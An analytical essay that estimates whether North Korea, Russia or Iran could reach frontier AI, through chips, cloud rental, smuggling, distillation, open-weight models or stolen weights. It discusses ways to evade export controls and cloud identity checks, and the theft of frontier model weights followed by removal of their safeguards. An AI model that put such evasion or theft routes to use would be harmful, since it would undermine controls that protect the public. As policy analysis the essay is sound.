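North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s and produced Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go, in 1998. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 article by the analyst Hyuk Kim for the Stimson Center's website 38 North, describes the institutions that followed. In 2013 the government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which became part of a new Ministry of Information Industry in 2021. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre in 2014 that works on speech recognition, text recognition and interpretation, and many other universities have started AI programmes since 2018. One company advertises phones that recognise faces and voices, and another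 sells surveillance cameras that use neural networks.

Much of the research concerns civilian problems, such as forecasting droughts and air pollution or monitoring the turbines in hydroelectric plants. The most plainly military study that Hyuk Kim describes dates from 2022 and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program fought simulated battles and earned rewards for winning, for the proportion of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. The study cites Chinese work on air combat, and Hyuk Kim thinks the researchers may intend to build something the army could use, but he calls the present simulations "embryonic". Such a program can be useful to an artillery officer without helping AI research.

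In 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, Hyuk Kim estimated the country's AI research output by searching an international database for about 800 technical terms. He found 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. North Korea ranked 145th of 160 countries, around the level of Togo, while China had about 860,000 publications. The North Korean count could be too low, because the database leaves out the country's own journals, or too high, because some of the search terms also pick up papers that have little to do with AI.

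The same study found co-authors at 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries, even though a United Nations resolution of November 2016 prohibits scientific cooperation with North Korea. About 70 of the publications had Chinese co-authors. Many of the papers with other countries did not involve AI directly. Two exceptions were a 2017 paper on controlling motors for industrial robots, with a co-author at the University of Detroit Mercy, and a 2019 paper on reading printed Chinese characters, with a co-author at George Mason University's campus in South Korea. The motor project may have finished before the ban. One of the North Koreans on that paper had taken his doctorate at Northeastern University in China. Study abroad may matter more than the papers, because students can use better computers there than at home.

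Yoon listed 19 papers on AI or computer networks from the first 2025 issues of three North Korean computing journals. Their topics include correcting the colours in underwater photographs, tracing coronary arteries in scans, recognising Korean speech and identifying users by how they type. Yoon considers the methods up to date by international standards, which seems generous because the best-known ones, such as YOLO for detecting objects and U-Net for analysing images, date from around 2015, before the transformer. A paper on answering questions apparently uses a type of network from the 1990s that transformers have replaced in leading language models. None of the 19 titles mentions training a large language model.

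The Korea Daily's *North Korea to launch AI education through new university programs* reports that Kim Il Sung University's AI institute hopes to use GPT technology to develop tools that can eventually replace human intellectual labour. A researcher there had earlier said that ChatGPT offered lessons in absorbing advanced technology and adapting it to local needs. The university has not shown a comparable model of its own.

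### Which chips do they have?

The best public evidence on hardware comes from a study of North Korean image and speech research, published in November 2025 by South Korea's government-funded Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS). According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the INSS found that North Korean researchers had concentrated on lightweight algorithms that work with little power and data. It warned that these could help with surveillance, false identities and cryptocurrency theft.

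Particle.news's *South Korean Report* adds that the researchers used Nvidia GeForce RTX 2700 graphics cards. Nvidia does not seem to have made a card with that name, so this is probably an error for the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018. It has 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of what an H100 has, and does 8-bit arithmetic at roughly a sixteenth of the speed. Even the 8 billion parameters of Iran's small Dorna-2 model take up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, twice the card's capacity, and training the model would take several times more memory. A developer can split a model across many cards, but gaming cards exchange data slowly, which wastes much of their speed.

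Patrick correctly describes the hardware as banned in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, but American sanctions cover almost all technology exports to North Korea, so a gaming card is banned as well as an H100. The finding shows that some banned hardware gets past sanctions, but it does not show that North Korea has obtained the kind of chips used to train frontier models.

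The INSS published a second report in June 2026. According to a summary by the specialist outlet NK News, carried in Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026), North Korea relies on older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and cyber purposes. Qualcomm is best known for phone chips, which can run a small finished model inside a phone, a camera or a drone but are a poor choice for training a large one. NK News takes the report to suggest that the country can make some progress without advanced AI infrastructure. That is compatible with premise 2, since frontier training needs such infrastructure.

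Going by the published summaries, neither report gives a number of chips. A secret military laboratory with better hardware would also have no reason to mention that hardware in a journal. Still, if advanced chips were plentiful in North Korea, some would probably have reached the leading civilian institutes.

### Could Russia or a cloud company help?

In June 2024 North Korea and Russia signed a treaty that encourages joint research in several fields, including AI. That October they held an information technology exhibition in North Korea and signed an agreement to cooperate in that field. Yoon thinks Chinese or Indian technology might also reach North Korea through Russia.

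The treaty could lead more North Korean students to train in Russia, where they would have better equipment and more access to foreign research than at home. It is unclear how many are studying AI there now. Russia can teach them to train a decent model but has few chips to give North Korea.

Renting chips looks easier. Hyuk Kim pointed out in 2024 that cloud companies rent out Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips over the internet, while sanctions and export controls deal mainly with physical goods. North Korea could afford the rent. A training run the size of GigaChat 4's would take 1,000 H100s about 142 days and cost around $8.5 million, assuming a price of $2.50 an hour for each chip.

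A North Korean front company would have to get past the cloud provider's identity checks, and the country has people with much practice at that. It would also have to keep up the deception for months while using enough chips to attract attention. There appears to be no public evidence that North Korea has rented a cluster this large. Doing so would only repeat what Sber has already done.

### What does AI do for the state now?

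AI already helps North Korea earn money. Many of its programmers take remote jobs with foreign companies under false names and send their earnings to the regime. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (February 2026), these workers use language models to write a CV for each job and to answer questions during interviews. Since the third quarter of 2025, investigators have also seen more of them using deepfake images and altered voices. These tools help one person hold several jobs at once.

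The article describes one worker who got an interview with an AI organisation through a recruiter in Florida. He copied the interview's subtitles into a language model, which gave him quick answers to technical questions. About 20 other companies expressed interest in him the same day, all for AI development jobs. The account comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, so nobody else can check the details, but it fits the wider pattern.

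These jobs are the part of the scheme most relevant to a takeoff. Some workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and an AI company's training methods might be worth far more to North Korea than a salary. 38 North cites reports that military intelligence has set up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train hackers. The unit could combine what workers have learned abroad, but it would still have to test those methods on whatever chips it had.

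Hackers use AI to write malicious code, find errors in it and compose convincing emails to their targets. Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor, considers it highly likely that North Korea lets trainee hackers use ChatGPT under supervision, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*. 38 North describes the state as an opportunist that would rather adapt other people's software than develop its own. North Korean hackers were very successful before they had AI, so it probably lets them do more of the same work, more quickly.

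There is less evidence about weapons. Fidelity's *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*, a Reuters report from March 2025, describes Kim's inspection of new equipment. The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* quotes Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean member of parliament, as saying that one series of attack drones probably has "rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets. He was judging mainly from what North Korea chose to show. Hemmings (2026), writing for RUSI, a British defence institute, describes a growing drone industry and new work on AI, but thinks the army is most likely far from an integrated command system like the one the United States is pursuing. As in Russia, the AI in such a drone could be a small vision model on a cheap chip.

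### What would $2 billion buy?

North Korean hackers stole roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, by the usual outside estimates. The figure is uncertain because it is difficult to attribute a theft to a particular country, and the state received less than the amount stolen because launderers keep part of the proceeds. Suppose the state had the full $2 billion and spent all of it on AI chips.

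An installed H100e might cost $40,000, including its share of the server, the network and the building. At that price, the $2 billion would buy 50,000 H100e, or about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Smugglers would charge more. Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for chips, so the second row of the table triples the cost of the whole installation. The training times assume 40% of an H100's theoretical speed, as before.

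| Price per installed H100e | H100e for $2 billion | Share of OpenAI's stock | Electricity needed | Time to repeat Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 50,000 | 3% | 55 megawatts | 10 months |
| $120,000 | about 17,000 | 1% | 18 megawatts | 2.4 years |

The figure in the first row is surprisingly high for such a poor country. With the money it steals in one year, North Korea could in theory take less than a year to repeat the largest training run that has a published estimate. But it would have no chips to spare for experiments, and the leading laboratories would have advanced further by the time it finished. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, a rate at which it would spend $2 billion in about two weeks.

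The state also has other uses for the money. 38 North reports that North Korea's remote workers' earnings support weapons programmes, ports and other construction, and the stolen cryptocurrency presumably has to pay for similar things. Matching OpenAI's stock of chips at $40,000 per H100e would cost about $70 billion, or 35 years of theft at the 2025 rate.

The electricity figures assume about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, OpenAI's average at the end of 2025. The South Korean government estimates that North Korea generates roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of nearly 3 GW. Estimating this from outside a closed country is difficult, but the figure is probably good enough for the comparison. The 50,000 H100e would need about 2% of that supply, though older chips might need nearly twice as much. A dictator could reserve 2% for a favoured project, but he would have to take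 it from factories or homes that are already short of electricity. A cluster the size of OpenAI's would draw 1.9 GW, about two-thirds of all the electricity North Korea generates.

North Korea's first constraint is the supply of chips. It could pay for thousands of advanced chips and find the power to run them, but it has no public supplier and cannot make them itself. Even its leading institutes seem to work with gaming cards. Smuggling in a few dozen servers would be a large improvement, but North Korea, like Russia, would struggle to buy chips in large numbers.

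People would probably be the next constraint. North Korea's hackers show that it can train very good programmers, and it can order them to work on whatever it likes. But there is no sign that any of them has managed a training run across thousands of chips, and they could hardly learn to without chips to practise on. Money would start to matter at a few tens of thousands of H100e, especially at smugglers' prices. Electricity would become a national problem only at several hundred thousand H100e.

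## Could they get there with other people's models and chips?

North Korea, Iran and Russia all use AI that other people built, and better models become available to them every few months. Premise 3 looks right for now, because none of the ways around their shortages seems to provide enough chips for a takeoff. A copied model also starts to go out of date as soon as the state gets it.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

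In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind open-weight models are.

Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Chris McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations cited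 an American and British government assessment of Kimi K3, which he considered the best open-weight model. The assessment put it about six months behind the best American models in cyber capabilities, though its developer, Moonshot, claims that it rivals them.

So any government can get a free model that is roughly four to seven months behind the frontier. The evidence for this route is better than for any other in this section.

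But that does not put the government four to seven months away from starting a takeoff. The leading laboratories can download the same file, so it gives the state no advantage over them. To get a better model, the state has to wait for the next release or train its own. A lag of a few months would also matter much more if the leaders sped up. If AI made their research ten times as fast, they would make as much progress in six months as they now make in five years.

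Developers might also stop publishing weights. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that Chinese laboratories now keep their best models to themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports signs of this at Alibaba and describes Meta backing away from open release, but notes that other companies have moved toward it.

In the worst case, somebody publishes a model good enough to automate most AI research. All three states would then have the central part of the loop for free, and what they could do with it would depend on their chips.

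### How many copies could a state run?

A model the size of GigaChat 4 has 708 billion parameters, which take up 708 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more memory, 141 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s therefore has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold the whole model with 420 gigabytes to spare. At $40,000 per chip, the price assumed for North Korea, the server would cost about $320,000. Any of the three governments could afford three times that.

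One copy of the model can serve many agents, which are programs that each work on a task independently. The server reads the weights once to produce the next token for every agent, but each agent also needs its own memory for the text it is working on. At the H200's rated speed of 4.8 terabytes a second, the eight chips could read everything in their memory about 34 times a second, so each agent would get at most 34 tokens a second. In practice, each would probably get far fewer, but still more than anyone can type.

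Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 agents at once on one of its internal platforms. How many chips a state would need to match this depends on how much memory each agent uses, which varies with task length and model design.

| Memory per agent | Agents per server | Servers for 30,000 agents | H200 chips | Cost at $40,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 gigabytes | 10 | 3,000 | 24,000 | $960 million |
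| 8.4 gigabytes | 50 | 600 | 4,800 | $192 million |
| 2.1 gigabytes | 200 | 150 | 1,200 | $48 million |

The middle row is a rough guess for long research tasks. On that basis, Sber's few thousand H100e could run well over 10,000 agents if the bank used them for nothing else. Iran could have run several hundred before the war, on the higher estimate of its capacity. North Korea would need 89 of its 8-gigabyte gaming cards just to store one copy of the model, and the slow connections between the cards would make that copy almost useless.

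These numbers are surprisingly favourable to Russia, which might have enough AI agents but would be short of chips for their experiments. Suppose a state has 5,000 H200s and uses half of them to run about 15,600 agents. The other 2,500 chips are left for experiments and training, or one chip for every six agents. A laboratory with OpenAI's roughly 870,000 H100e for research and development could run 30,000 of the same agents and have about 29 chips left for each, which is about 180 times as much compute per agent for testing ideas. If experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, most of the state's agents would spend their time waiting for chips.

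### How much does distillation help?

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the expensive trial and error behind a stronger model. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, which gives it a lead of about eight months. They also cite an American industry estimate that countering Chinese distillation of American models could add about seven months. If both figures are right, distillation takes away almost half of what would otherwise be a 15-month lead. Both figures are hard to check. The compute comparison comes from work that the think tank IFP has not yet published, and the industry behind the distillation estimate would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese rivals.

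Epoch AI discusses an experiment in which a developer trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The small model scored 93.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 97.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap was wider on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the small model scored 59.1% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%.

Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold.

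The three states are much more than tenfold behind in computing power. If Sber has 3,500 H100e, that is about one five-hundredth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so cutting the compute needed fivefold would still leave a hundredfold gap. Very small models also learn less from a teacher model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 49.1% on GPQA after the same kind of training, and Iran's best-documented language model is about that size.

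Still, a small final training run can produce a very good model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. That is close to the middle estimate for GigaChat 4 and about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, about the same as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates Moonshot's efficiency. Even so, if GigaChat 4 is much weaker than the best Chinese models, the size of its final run will not fully explain why. Moonshot may have had more compute for experiments, better data or stronger researchers.

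Developers can copy methods as well as outputs. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method the day it appeared might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep working in the meantime.

Copying is mainly a way to catch up. A model that learns only from another model's outputs has no obvious way to become much better overall than its teacher. Epoch AI argues that a follower has to find better methods or data of its own to overtake the leaders, though this would be easier from close behind. Laboratories can also keep their best models for themselves or selected customers, which would leave outsiders only weaker models to copy.

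Nobody has shown publicly how much distillation the three states do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to copy the reasoning of Gemini, Google's main model, in languages other than English. That would be useful to developers in Russia or Iran, but also to those in many other countries. Google attributed the distillation attempts it stopped to companies and researchers around the world but didn't name any countries.

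### Could they steal a better model?

A thief could get a newer model than anyone can download, perhaps one its developer had never released. Fist and colleagues write that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it, but they give no example. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights, and Google Threat Intelligence Group did not see any of the state hacking groups it tracks attack a frontier model directly in 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because a victim might not notice a theft or might keep it quiet.

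In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. Fist and colleagues report that no commercial AI data centre was close to level 5 as of August 2026. They want the American government to build a secure prototype, and cite RAND's estimate that a full-size secure data centre for inference would cost $277 million to $345 million. OpenAI spent about that much on cloud compute each week in 2025, so money is probably not the main obstacle to better protection.

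Russia is probably the most capable of the three at this kind of spying. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts show that its hackers can break into companies that have strong reasons to protect themselves, and some of its remote workers have applied for jobs at AI companies. The laboratories may not be able to keep all three states out.

If one of these states did steal a frontier model, it could remove the safeguards and use the model for hacking, weapons research or, as Aschenbrenner fears, AI research. With a few thousand chips it might run thousands of copies, if the model was no larger than GigaChat 4. But as in the earlier example, a thief with 1% of the laboratory's chips would do only 1% of its research, so the stolen model would soon be out of date and the thief would have to steal its successor too.

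### Is China a guide to chip smuggling?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got 660,000 H100e of chips into China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and slightly more than SpaceXAI had at the time.

One of Epoch's two methods for making this estimate was to add up the chips that prosecutors and journalists believe smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diverted compute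 comes to light.

The other method was to multiply the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The median estimates were about 530,000 H100e for diversion and 700,000 for resale. The two are encouragingly close, but they share some cases, and the detection rate is largely a guess based on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

No comparable estimate appears to exist for Russia, Iran or North Korea. Nothing known about Russian computing rules out smuggling at 2% of the median estimate for China. That would have given Russia about 13,000 H100e, several times what Sber's models seem to have needed.

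But China is an unusually good market for smugglers. It has many rich technology companies competing for chips, and Chinese law does not prohibit selling the chips that America restricts. In 2024 a reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. With so much demand, a broker can make a business of setting up front companies and finding suppliers.

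China's smugglers can also hide among legitimate trade. Southeast Asia has a large and growing data centre industry, so a big order from Malaysia is not suspicious in itself. According to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. An unknown company that ordered the same amount for a country on Iran's border would probably face many more questions. But inspections don't always work. Nvidia sent staff to check the installation of one $120 million order from a Chinese broker because the order was so large, and Epoch still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

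Prices also suggest that China is easier to supply than Iran. Epoch reports that smuggled chips in China can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, while Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, close to the normal price of an H100.

Russia may be able to buy directly from China's grey market. China and Hong Kong already supply nearly all of its recorded imports of AI-related chips, and a broker in Shenzhen could sell to Russian buyers as easily as to Chinese ones if the Russians paid more. A government might also be willing to pay prices that would ruin a company. If any of the three states obtained chips on the scale that China has, it would have more than a third of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and premises 2 and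 3 would both be much weaker. Both premises therefore depend on how well the controls work in practice, which could change.

### Would anyone sell or rent them the chips?

Sber has been looking for Chinese chips, and Huawei is the obvious supplier. Anthropic, which is not neutral on export controls, cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

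If Nvidia sells 15 million H100 equivalents in 2026, which is only a rough guess, Huawei will make about 4% as many, or 600,000. A tenth of Huawei's output would give Russia 60,000, far more than it seems to have now. The Chinese government could transform Russian AI by supplying that many, although Russia would still have only about 3% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The chips would have to come from Chinese companies that do not have enough themselves. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that limited access to compute constrains Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. There appears to be no public evidence that China has diverted chips from its own companies to Russia, let alone to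 Iran or North Korea.

Renting chips has worked well for Chinese developers. Fist and colleagues report that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips through cloud services in Thailand. McGuire notes that the White House also accuses Moonshot of using data illicitly obtained from American laboratories. If both claims are right, a company can get within about six months of the frontier, at least in cyber capabilities, by combining rented chips with copied data.

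Chinese companies can often rent restricted chips legally, but the three states could not easily do the same. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies still have to check customers against sanctions lists, and Russia's Sber is under American blocking sanctions. A front company might hide the real customer for the few months that one training run takes. A takeoff on rented chips would require a much larger cluster, possibly for years, and the cloud company could end it at any time by closing the account.

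A state could combine several of these methods. Suppose Russia collected 60,000 H100e from Huawei and smugglers, and distillation made each one five times as useful. For catching up, Russia would have the equivalent of 300,000 H100e, almost three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2023. It might well train a model only several months behind the best. But distillation saves compute only while there is a stronger model to copy. As Russia approached the frontier, the saving would disappear and it would be competing with 60,000 H100e again.

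China's experience supports this. Copying has kept China close to the frontier but has not put it ahead, even though its developers have excellent researchers and use smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation on a far larger scale than Russia could. An earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by less than four.

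### What have the three states gained so far?

The three states have so far obtained some models to adapt and a small number of chips from others. All three also use commercial AI services for hacking or propaganda, and the public evidence is best for this use.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that AI had become an essential tool for government-backed hackers from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia, who used it in late 2025 to do research, choose targets and write deceptive messages. One North Korean group, which poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to study defence and cybersecurity companies, including their job roles and salaries. But Google had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that fundamentally changed the threat.

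Google Threat Intelligence Group's next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, was more worrying. For the first time, Google had found an attack on a previously unknown software flaw that it believed was developed with AI. It attributed the attack to criminals, not a state. But a North Korean group had sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws, and hackers with apparent links to Russia had used AI-written code to disguise malware aimed at Ukrainian organisations. A pro-Russian propaganda campaign had probably used AI to imitate the voices of real journalists. Google repeated its earlier finding of no breakthrough, but only for propaganda. *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), by the security company Trend Micro, also found groups aligned with Russia and North Korea using commercial AI in the first half of the year.

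Hackers may soon have much better tools. Fist and colleagues expect that by the end of 2026 Chinese organisations will be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. If a Chinese company published the weights of such a model, hackers in all three states could use it without needing an account that a provider could close.

Google can see what people ask Gemini, but not what they ask an open-weight model on their own server, so state hackers may already be further along than Google's reports suggest. Better hacking tools could also help a state steal a frontier model, which it would then have to run on whatever chips it had.

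## Would falling costs, or a pause by the leaders, let them catch up?

Training a model of any given ability takes less compute every year. A sanctioned state with a modest stock of chips will therefore eventually be able to match today's best models, perhaps quite soon. That does not make it a takeoff threat while the leaders keep working, because they use the same efficiency gains to build something better. If the leaders paused, the models the state had to match would stop improving, and premise 3 would get weaker every year unless somebody also controlled chips and research.

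### Who gains when training gets cheaper?

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets better performance for the same money.

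If a large company, a smaller one and an individual each have a fixed budget, then as training gets cheaper, the large company reaches a new capability first, followed by the smaller company and finally the individual. By then the large company has moved on to things the others can't afford. In practice, budgets have also grown, and the leaders' advantage grew even as older capabilities spread. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

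The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a rich developer can gain almost nothing by spending more, and everyone else can catch up. AI research has no obvious ceiling of that kind, but a pause would create one by law.

Followers also have to learn the new methods. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Few of them are likely to move to Russia, and even fewer to Iran or North Korea.

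### How fast does the cost fall?

Published estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency range from about 3 times to about 60 times. If a training run takes 9,000 chips today, then a year from now an equally good model would take 3,000 chips at the lowest rate and 150 at the highest.

The estimate of 3 comes from earlier work by Anson Ho and others on language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 64, which includes every other estimate here.

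The estimate of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put models on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is the training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They found k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed C therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. One Llama generation gives 4 times a year and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

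The estimates of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of model ability, Scher tracked over time the smallest training run that had reached it, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median improvement across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores with better data was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

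The individual results vary widely. The compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year at one score and only twofold at another. A commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both, which left the median at 16 and lowered the average to 44. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the method unreliable. Even so, their forecasts for the next year's improvement were close, at about 20 times and 13 times.

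The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest leaves out everything after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason, although many recent gains have come from that stage. Ho and colleagues also dropped distilled models from their main estimate, because a student model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. Scher kept them because a follower will use whatever models exist. His figures are therefore the most relevant to a state copying the leaders, but they probably overstate its progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests in such indexes. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and does not claim much confidence in it.

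A small developer might not get the full benefit of falling costs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the measured gains to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for progress in general. The experiments were small, so the paper extrapolates a long way to reach the scale of real models. Epoch AI adds that much of the remaining progress probably comes from better data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. A sanctioned state can use the transformer freely but would have to make, copy or steal the data.

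### How long would a state with 10,000 chips need?

Suppose a state has 10,000 H100e, probably more than Sber has, and uses all of them for six months on one training run. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²⁵ in half a year. That is about an eighth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The state could match Grok 4 once training had become 8.3 times as efficient. If efficiency improves g times a year, the wait in years is

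t = ln 8.3 / ln g

With 1,000 H100e the state would need an 83-fold improvement. The table also shows how large the leaders' biggest training run would be by the end of each wait if it kept growing fivefold a year, the past rate given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Efficiency gain per year | Wait with 10,000 H100e | Leaders' largest run by then | Wait with 1,000 H100e | Leaders' largest run by then |
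|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.9 years | about 20 times Grok 4 | 4.0 years | about 600 times Grok 4 |
| 6 times | 1.2 years | about 7 times | 2.5 years | about 50 times |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | about 3.5 times | 1.6 years | about 13 times |
| 60 times | 0.5 years | about 2 times | 1.1 years | about 6 times |

The wait starts in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, and the state then needs six months for the training run. It would have its model between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 with 10,000 H100e, or between early 2027 and early 2030 with 1,000. The largest figures for the leaders are doubtful, because even they might not be able to afford a run 600 times the size of Grok 4's.

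These estimates of the wait assume that the state learns each new method as soon as the leaders do, has data of similar quality and completes the run without problems. They also assume that efficiency improves equally at every scale. The first assumption is the most generous by far, because Sber's engineers are good at adapting published designs but can't adapt methods that the laboratories keep secret.

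Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model described earlier, matched Grok 4 within six months, using about as much compute as 1,000 H100e can supply in half a year. That is shorter than every estimated wait for a developer with 1,000 H100e, so the estimates may be too long for one with very good methods and data.

A state that matched Grok 4 would still be behind the leaders. They advance through both larger runs and better methods, while a state with a fixed stock of chips has only better methods. If methods improve threefold a year and the leaders' runs grow fivefold, the state moves at ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 5), or 41%, of the leaders' speed and falls about seven months further behind every year. If methods improve 60-fold a year, it moves at 72% of their speed and falls just over three months further behind every year. Distillation might let it do better until it got close to the models it was copying.

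Buying new chips on a fixed budget would help only a little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, far below the growth in the leaders' training runs.

### What changes if the leaders stop?

Suppose the leaders had stopped in mid-2026 after a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough extrapolation used earlier for the largest run at that time. A state with 10,000 H100e would need methods 33 times as efficient to match it. At the published rates of efficiency improvement, that would take between 0.9 and 3.2 years, or between 1.4 and 5.3 years for a state with 1,000 H100e, plus six months for the run in either case. The state would then have caught up, because the leaders' models would not have improved.

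This assumes that methods keep improving at the old rate, but the leading laboratories do much of the research that improves them. If they stopped their research as well as their training, progress would slow. Research cited earlier found that methods improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year at small scale. At that rate, the state with 10,000 H100e would need nearly nine years. A pause that stopped large training runs but let the laboratories keep publishing better methods would help small developers a great deal.

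To start a takeoff, the state would have to advance beyond the point where the leaders paused, not just reach it. It would have to do this by itself, with about one eighty-seventh of the compute that OpenAI probably had for research at the end of 2025. With equally good software, a year of OpenAI's research at that scale would take the state 87 years, or about nine if extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. While the leaders are racing, such a slow project doesn't matter because it never gets close to them. A pause would give it time, and every gain in efficiency would shorten the work.

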